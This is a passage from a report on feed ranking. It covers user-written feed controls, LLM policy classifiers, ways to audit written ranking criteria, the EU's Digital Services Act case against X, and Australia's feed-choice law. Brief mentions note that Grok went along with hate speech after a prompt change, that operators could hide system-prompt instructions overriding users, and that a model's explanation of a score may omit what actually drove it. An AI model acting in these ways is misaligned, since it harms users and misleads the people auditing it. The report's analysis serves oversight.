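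Written requests for "more" or "less" of something are vague about the amount, whereas TikTok's sliders and Kolluri and colleagues' value weights require people to choose one. A feed built on stated wishes may also rank posts partly by engagement. *Bonsai* measures popularity as likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies, so replies from an argument raise a post's popularity score even when the feed's owner asked for less arguing.

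### Requests on top of an engagement ranker

Meta feeds users' requests into its existing ranking system. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes the usual steps of shortlisting about 10 to 100 videos, making predictions about them and scoring them. An interest that a user declares can change which videos are shortlisted or how they score. Meta hasn't published how much weight it gives a request compared with its predictions.

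*CLEAR* (2026), which describes Instagram's system for interests that people declare in words, has the best figures on how well such steering works. The system responded to 79.6% of newly declared interests, and its matching recommendations reached 82.6% of eligible users. In an independent check of a sample of recommendations that the system attributed to a declared interest, 87.2% were on topic.

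That is respectable for a service as large as Instagram. But the figures cover only topics, which are the easiest part of a request to satisfy. A recommended post can be on topic and still be the kind the user wanted to avoid.

*CLEAR* also reports a randomized test of a new way to choose which topics to fetch videos for. Compared with the old method, the new one increased by 2.43% the number of days on which users received something they had explicitly asked for. It also raised by 8.34% the rate at which active interests produced a matching video that the user watched for at least three seconds, so success at serving a stated interest is still measured partly by whether people keep watching.

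Platforms have a commercial reason to keep it that way. *Bonsai* cites a long-running Twitter test in which people with a newest-first feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and 2020 Meta experiments where partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Showing a user more baseball doesn't hurt a platform's business and may increase use. Asking for a calmer feed that takes ten minutes a day would be a much better test of whether users control the feed, because granting that request could reduce use.

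### How people got on with written controls

The *Bonsai* study gave the tool to 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. The users built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. Seven annotators then judged posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' written preferences. They rated 70% of the posts relevant, 16% not relevant, and 7% as posts the tool should have excluded.

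This measures whether posts fitted what users wrote, which isn't quite the same as what they wanted. Four participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes because the first result was good enough. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. The group was too small and unusual for the proportions to mean much, but the range of outcomes is believable.

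Some of the successes would be hard to achieve with a mute button. One participant wanted to see research posts but not political posts from the people they followed, and got that. Another liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would then show them more posts like it.

Participants' main difficulty was putting what they wanted into words. One person couldn't define a type of promotional post that bothered them, and another struggled to describe their own sense of humour. A third asked for neutral sources but said that a little liberal bias was fine and ruled out conservative outlets. Another participant acknowledged that engagement rankers can also build an echo chamber, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules."

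Better questions help users explain what they want from a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, participants described a Bluesky feed themselves and also answered an interview designed to expose gaps and edge cases in what they wanted. They significantly preferred the feeds built from the interviews. Facebook's follow-up questions could also expose these gaps if they ask about cases like the furious post instead of just offering more topics.

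*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a larger test that ran for several months on live traffic from adults in the United States and Canada. A language model wrote suggested requests to suit the moment, and people used these much more than the fixed options beside them. The full system reduced what the researchers treat as signs of a bad experience. In a version that had the suggestion buttons but not the software that acted on them, use of the controls rose by 3.30%, but the feed didn't significantly improve.

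A company can't show that people are in control by counting how often they press a button. Users' own judgement isn't a reliable check either, since people in the value-slider study often failed to recognise the feed ranked by their own settings.

Most people may never write an instruction. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that MySky, a Bluesky feed with sliders for its sources and ranking, had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026. That is a good start for a new tool, but Bluesky has more than 43 million users, so the default feed will matter more than any control for a long time.

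### When the platform writes the instructions

A platform can apply the same technique to all its users by giving a language model the platform's content policy as a prompt. LinkedIn's managers already do this to grade samples of the feed, and the eight questions in the experiment on hostile posts also worked as a policy.

The older method is to have people label thousands of posts under the policy and train a classifier on the labels. If the policy changes, the operator has to redo much of that work, whereas with a prompt the operator can just edit a sentence. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025, for this purpose. The operator supplies a written policy with each piece of content, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

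Open models make oversight easier because an auditor who has the policy and the posts can download the same model and repeat the labelling. If a model runs only on a company's servers, the auditor depends on the company to keep the old version available.

Fast editing is also a danger, since a platform can change a policy for millions of people before anyone has tested the new wording. A sensible precaution is to run the old and new versions on the same posts. Suppose the old wording flags 80 posts out of 1,000 and the new wording flags 140, with 70 flagged by both. The total rises by 60, but 80 decisions change, because the new wording flags 70 extra posts and releases 10. Someone should read those 80 posts before the change goes live, because they show what the edit does much better than the new wording does.

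MySky's team decides how to score a post as "constructive", and each user moves a slider to set how much that score counts relative to predicted engagement. The user can see the exact weight but still relies on the team's definition of "constructive".

### Are written criteria easier to oversee?

The argument for written instructions is that far more people can read a sentence than a neural network. A journalist or a member of parliament can object to "demote posts that insult people for their politics" without training in statistics. Grok's users caught one bad instruction by reading the prompt, but xAI's published copy later proved incomplete, and readers could not object to the instructions it omitted.

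If a platform kept dated versions of its policy, as LinkedIn does, people could ask why it had narrowed its definition of "insult" a month before an election. People can compare X's signal weights in the same way, but a change in the weight on replies is weak evidence of which posts the company wanted to promote, and a rewritten definition gives a better clue to the company's purpose.

An auditor can also test written criteria by removing a phrase. They could rank the same candidate posts with and without "less outrage" and count the differences. Because language models don't always give the same ranking twice, the auditor also needs to repeat the unchanged instruction as a control. If repeating it replaces 3 of the top 20 posts on average, and deleting the phrase replaces 9, the phrase has an effect. If deleting the phrase also replaces 3, it probably has no effect. The test takes little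 work, and nothing quite like it exists for a preference that a ranker has learned from clicks, because that preference isn't written as text that an auditor could delete.

Critics correctly reply that a policy's text doesn't determine how the model behaves, as laboratory results on wording and input order show. A signal weight of 5 multiplies every predicted reply by 5, but the model's interpretation of "outrage" can vary from post to post. A platform can make the model's behaviour clearer, though not fully predictable, by publishing examples with its policy, including hard cases such as a furious post about a library.

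A model can explain its ranking, but the explanation may not describe what determined the result. Recent models scored the same text differently when its author label changed. If a model justified such a score by the quality of the writing alone, the explanation would sound reasonable but omit the label's effect. Testing the instructions, as xAI did with Grok, is more reliable, though explanations can suggest what to test.

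There may also be instructions that the user can't see. An operator's system prompt could tell the model to ignore requests about certain subjects, or to keep sponsored topics in the feed whatever the user writes. Some hidden limits are proper. Meta's Reels system, for example, reduces the spread of problematic content whether or not anyone has asked for it. But a user whose request fails can't tell whether the cause was a safety rule or a commercial one. There is no public evidence that Meta's feed controls contain secret commercial instructions, but outsiders can't rule it out.

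Model updates can change a feed even when the user's instructions stay the same. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* warns that its models and their inputs "change frequently". Engagement-trained rankers have the same problem, since platforms retrain those too, but a written instruction gives the operator something constant to test against. The operator can keep a few thousand posts, rank them under the same instruction before and after each update, and publish how many changed position.

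The hardest problem is the number of instructions. A platform-wide policy is one text, but if 1% of Instagram's 2 billion daily users each wrote one request, there would be 20 million requests. Nobody can read them all, and the same words may produce different feeds for different people.

Sampling solves part of this. To estimate how often the system follows requests, with a margin of error of five percentage points, an auditor needs about 400 randomly chosen requests, whether there are 200,000 in total or 20 million. *CLEAR* describes a similar check by Instagram, a direct review of 7,261 displayed interests from 393 users.

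A random sample can easily miss rare failures, however. If 1% of requests are in Welsh, a sample of 400 would contain about four, too few to show whether the system works in Welsh. Auditors would have to sample such groups deliberately, so they need to know which groups the system might serve badly.

### The records an auditor would need

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every instruction in force, including the system prompt, with dates | Whether a hidden instruction overrode the user's |
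| The model version and its settings | Whether a repeat of the ranking is a fair test |
| The candidate posts, in the order the model received them | Whether suitable posts were available at all |
| The score for each post and its final position | At which step the request lost its effect |
| The weight on the request compared with engagement | Whether the request set the ranking or only nudged it |
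| Results on a fixed set of posts before and after each change | Whether an update altered the feed |

A company could also easily record where each of a user's preferences came from. In *PILOT*, every entry in the preference list shows whether it came from a reaction to a post, manual editing, or a language model's suggestion that the user accepted. Without that information, a company could describe a topic as the user's choice when its own software had inferred it and the user had never deleted it.

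Keeping these records for every feed would take a lot of storage, and many would be sensitive. One *Bonsai* participant wanted to see less about a conflict that was harming their mental health and felt it was wrong even to write that down. People may stop making honest requests if they think strangers will read them. A platform could instead keep complete records for a random sample of requests, remove the names, and let auditors work with them on its own secure systems, provided the auditors, rather than the company, choose the sample.

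## The European Union's case on X's recommender

The European Union can legally demand many of the records that an outside auditor of a feed would need. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. By early December 2026, it had apparently announced no finding on X's recommender, and X had replaced the ranker in the meantime.

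### What the law requires

Article 27 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any ways users can change them. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most and give reasons for their relative importance.

The very large services have further duties:

- Article 34: assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and also before launching any functionality likely to have a critical impact on them.
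- Article 35: reduce those risks with reasonable and proportionate measures, which can include changing the recommender.
- Article 37: pay for an independent audit every year.
- Article 38: offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's interests or behaviour.
- Article 40: give regulators and approved researchers access to data, and explain the recommender's design, logic and testing to regulators who ask.

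Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content, but also harm to elections, public debate, mental health and fundamental rights. A political tilt in a feed could therefore fall under Article 34 even if every post in it is lawful.

Researchers have two routes to data. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the results and can keep the data secure. The platform may object that sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or create a security weakness, but it must then propose another way of providing what the researchers need. For data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts, the platform must give qualifying researchers access without undue delay.

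### Three years of proceedings

The Commission opened its proceedings on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). They examined, among other things, whether X was managing the risks from its recommender. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about the recommender and any recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about further changes that year. These documents could show whether X knew about a tilt in the recommender and chose to keep it.

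On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2025) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark that anyone could buy, an inadequate public archive of adverts, and a failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these concerned how X ranks posts, but the third still matters for ranking because audits of a feed need public posts as a baseline. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*).

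On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a new investigation into what the chatbot Grok produces, after people had used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. It separately extended the 2023 case to cover a change in how X orders posts, the "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system" described in a statement quoted in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026).

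"Grok-based" is a loose description of that switch. Phoenix shares only an architecture with Grok-1, so there is no ranking prompt for investigators to examine. The Commission still had good reason to extend the case, because X had replaced the whole ranker, and a new ranker trained on engagement can change what millions of people see whether or not it shares anything with a chatbot.

X's risk reports may not help much, because none of the three annual reports it had produced mentioned Grok as a possible risk, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Yet X has been building Grok into its service since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Article 34 covers a platform's "related systems", and Vergnolle argues that Grok is either a related system or part of X itself. The argument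 is stronger for the Grok models that label posts, because their labels can directly determine who sees a post.

One of X's reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that users made at least 23,000 such images with Grok and shared them in late 2025 and early 2026. X may have written the report before most of this happened, but a risk assessment is meant to anticipate such harm. The Grok investigation was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026.

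The Commission has moved further against TikTok, announcing on 6 November 2026 a preliminary finding that the For You feed breaks the DSA because the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects where this can harm people. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

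This is encouraging for anyone who wants a ruling on X, since the Commission was willing to treat the ordinary behaviour of an engagement-trained ranker as a possible breach, even if neither the content nor any one recommendation was illegal. A case about political tilt would be harder, because people widely agree that a stream of videos about self-loathing is bad for a depressed teenager but agree much less on what a fair political feed looks like.

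### The duties and the three roles

The DSA predates the use of language models in most feeds and doesn't distinguish between the roles they play. If applied sensibly, each of its duties would require different things depending on the model's role.

| Duty | Engagement-trained ranker | Content-reading model | Instruction-following ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parameters (Article 27) | The predicted actions that matter most, and their weights | Any label that moves many posts, and its definition | The written criteria, including the operator's own |
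| Risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Measurements of real feeds; changes to weights or training data | Error rates by group and language; changes to definitions | Tests of each new wording and each new model |
| Audit (Article 37) | Model parameters, users' histories and weights | Prompts, model version and a sample of labelled posts | Prompts, candidate posts and repeated runs |
| No profiling (Article 38) | A separate feed | Possible if it labels posts without using data about the reader | Possible if it infers nothing about the reader |
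| Data access (Article 40) | Who saw what, and results of internal experiments | Which authors and topics got each label | Dated copies of every instruction |

Article 38 requires a feed option that doesn't use profiling, and language models could improve on current practice most here. Phoenix relies on each person's history, so X can't use it for this option. Platforms usually offer a newest-first feed of followed accounts instead. An instruction-following ranker could do better by applying the same published criteria, such as "put original reporting first and repeated arguments last", to posts from the accounts each person follows.

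It's less clear whether a feed built on a user's own request would qualify. If someone types "more local news" and the system applies only those words, there is a good argument that it isn't profiling anyone. Meta's feeds combine requests like this with predictions from past behaviour, so they would not qualify.

### What is a main parameter?

In the DSA, "parameter" means something close to "criterion". Engineers also use the word for the millions of learned numbers inside a model. Publishing those numbers or linking to X's code would not help meet a duty to explain the feed in plain language. A list of some sixty predictions with their weights is precise, but few users could tell from it why they keep seeing arguments.

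A platform could find out which criteria matter most by removing them one at a time and re-ranking a sample of feeds. Suppose that removing X's prediction of replies changed an average of 14 of the 35 posts in a feed, while removing its prediction of copied links changed one. Predicted replies would then be a main parameter on any reasonable reading, and predicted copied links probably would not. X gives a copied link four times the weight of a reply, but a large weight may have little effect if the action is rare.

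The problem is harder when the model learned the preference in training and nobody chose it. If tests showed that Phoenix gave angry posts much more reach than calm posts on the same subjects, X could say that anger isn't one of its criteria, since the formula includes only predicted actions. A critic could answer that Article 27 requires the platform to explain why it suggests certain posts, and that "you tend to reply to posts like this, and those posts tend to be angry" is a truer explanation than "we predict replies".

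The critic's argument is more convincing, but the duty can't cover every pattern a model has learned, because nobody could list them all. One workable approach would be for X to name the criteria and their measured importance under Article 27, and to look for harmful learned patterns under Article 34. Finding those patterns requires measurements of what people see, which X could take and publish without revealing Phoenix's parameters.

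Written instructions fit Article 27 more naturally. If a platform prompted its ranker to favour "constructive" posts, it could print that instruction in its terms. It would also have to explain what "constructive" means in practice and mention anything that limits the instruction's effect, such as a shortlist already chosen by predicted engagement.

### When a change needs a new assessment

The annual assessment is too slow for a feed whose weights change every few weeks. Article 34 also requires an assessment before a platform deploys functionalities likely to have a "critical impact", but doesn't define the phrase. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the new investigation will consider whether X should have submitted a special report before deploying Grok's features. A decision on this question would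 give platforms their first real guidance on what counts as critical.

Replacing the main ranker should surely count. The number of words changed in a prompt does not indicate how large the effect will be. Three short lines led Grok to go along with hate speech in July 2025, while a long rewrite might not change any rankings. Requiring a full report for each edit would be unworkable and might discourage a company from fixing a bad instruction quickly.

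Platforms could instead test each edit on a fixed set of posts, with limits chosen in advance. Say a reply-bait label applies to 8% of the test posts from each of two parties. If a new wording brings this to 8.5% and 8.4%, the platform can record the result and carry on. If it brings the figures to 9% and 15%, the platform should assess the risk before using the new wording, because the label could take away most of a post's score. The same limits could apply to a new version of the model.

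A company that writes its own tests can write easy ones. X did not mention Grok in its reports, which suggests that regulators would need to see the test posts and the limits, and to add some posts of their own that the company hasn't seen.

### What an auditor could repeat

Phoenix's scores should be easy to reproduce with the same model and inputs. Because of candidate isolation, an auditor with the production model, one user's history and one post could check that post's score without rebuilding the rest of the feed. The main difficulty is preserving all three as they were on the day in question.

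Labels from a language model take more work to audit. An auditor would need the exact prompt and model version, and would have to run borderline posts several times. If the model labeled a post as bait in six runs out of ten, the auditor should report a close call, and a single run that matched the original label would prove very little. An instruction-following ranker is even harder to audit, because the order in which it receives the posts can affect the result.

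Reproducing a ranking confirms that the system works as recorded, but doesn't show how the ranking affects people or public debate. The platform's own experiments are probably the most valuable evidence of those effects. X runs several versions of its ranker at once, so it could compare how many of each party's posts each version showed people. Regulators can request data like this under Article 40, as can approved researchers who show that it bears on a systemic risk. Annual auditors could request it too, but they have some reason to avoid awkward questions because the platform chooses and pays them.

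### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's approach relies less on inspecting the ranker and more on letting people avoid it. In September 2026 its government announced My Feed, My Way, under which platforms would have to ask new and existing users what they want to see by default. Some reports described this as a move to chronological feeds. For example, Hutchinson (2026) wrote of "chronological defaults" in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. But the announcement, *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), describes a choice between personalised recommendations and posts from "the friends and creators they choose to follow", and doesn't mention the order of those posts.

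A platform could therefore comply and still rank friends' posts by predicted replies, or by a language model's assessment of them. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) makes the same point about order, and explains that a default matters more than a tab because an app can have a tab for followed accounts and still open on recommendations every time. Under the Australian plan, the user's choice should still apply the next day. The DSA's Article 38 requires platforms to provide an option, but not to ask each user to choose.

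Most experts would have gone further and made recommendations opt-in, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026). Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, ruled that out and chose a pop-up box. The pop-up at least avoids deciding for people, but its wording will matter a great deal, because the same button could be labelled "Keep my personalised feed" or "Let the app choose what I see".

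Parliament passed the wider law, the Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November 2026, and it takes effect in a year. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government gave individuals the right to sue platforms in return for the Greens' votes, which it needed in the Senate. No new button has appeared yet. The law firm Mallesons noticed that the September draft didn't directly mention the choice of feed, which seemed to depend on the minister's power to require "user empowerment tools". GeekRadar reports that the government is still consulting on the rules on which services must offer the choice and how it should work.

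Evidence on newest-first feeds is mixed, and it is only partly relevant if platforms may order posts from followed accounts as they like. In the experiments described above, newest-first feeds contained less anger and outrage than engagement-ranked feeds, but switching people to them had no detectable effect on political attitudes. In Meta's 2020 experiments, they also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Hutchinson notes that platforms have repeatedly complained that people say they prefer unranked feeds but then use them less, and asks whether using them less would be so bad.

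Newest-first order also rewards whoever posts most. If a reader follows 20 accounts, and 19 post twice a day while one posts 40 times, that one fills just over half the feed. A platform could fix this with a simple published rule, such as showing no more than three posts in a row from one author, without predicting anything about the reader.

The Australian law also imposes inspection duties. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that platforms must write annual risk assessments and flag major design changes that create new harms. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists provisions on data access for research and on sock-puppet identities, the test accounts that auditors of X have used. But an analysis from UTS, a university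 in Sydney, (2026) found little to suggest that the September draft would cover risks to elections or freedom of expression, which are central to the DSA. Unless later amendments changed this, the duty of care would not cover a politically tilted feed, and Australians' main protection against one would be the right to switch it off.

### Should governments influence ranking?

Critics in both places worry that rules about risky feeds let governments influence what people read. Australia's opposition said in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that protecting children must not become "an excuse to hand politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech". Even without an order to remove anything, a platform that faces a fine of 5 or 6% of its turnover may demote lawful posts on a sensitive subject to be safe. Language models make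 this easier because a single sentence added to the model's instructions can demote a whole category of posts.

When the Australian government announced the plan, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was "not about giving government control, it is about giving people control". That fairly describes the choice of feed, which favours no viewpoint, but not the whole bill. The September draft would have let the minister define new kinds of harm. The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) reports that the government dropped that power in October, after complaints that it could amount to political censorship, and added protections for public-interest journalism. Parliament can still add new harms, but it must do so openly, by passing a law.

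The DSA requires platforms to protect freedom of expression. Article 34 lists it among the rights that a feed can harm, and Article 35 requires platforms to consider fundamental rights when they choose how to reduce a risk. The platform proposes the measures and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. These safeguards still leave much to the judgment of the Commission, which is a political body as well as a regulator. Vergnolle reports that there is also intense political pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement.

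Duties to publish ranking criteria, keep prompts, give researchers access or offer a feed without profiling are much easier to defend against this objection, because a government can impose them without deciding which posts are good. The December 2025 fine rested on duties of this kind. To find that X's ranking harms public debate, the Commission would need a view of what healthy debate looks like, and any order to fix the ranking could shift attention from some political speakers to others. If the Commission reaches such a finding, it should publish the measurements behind it and require X to report how the remedy changes each side's reach, so that people can judge the regulator's influence on the feed as well as the company's.
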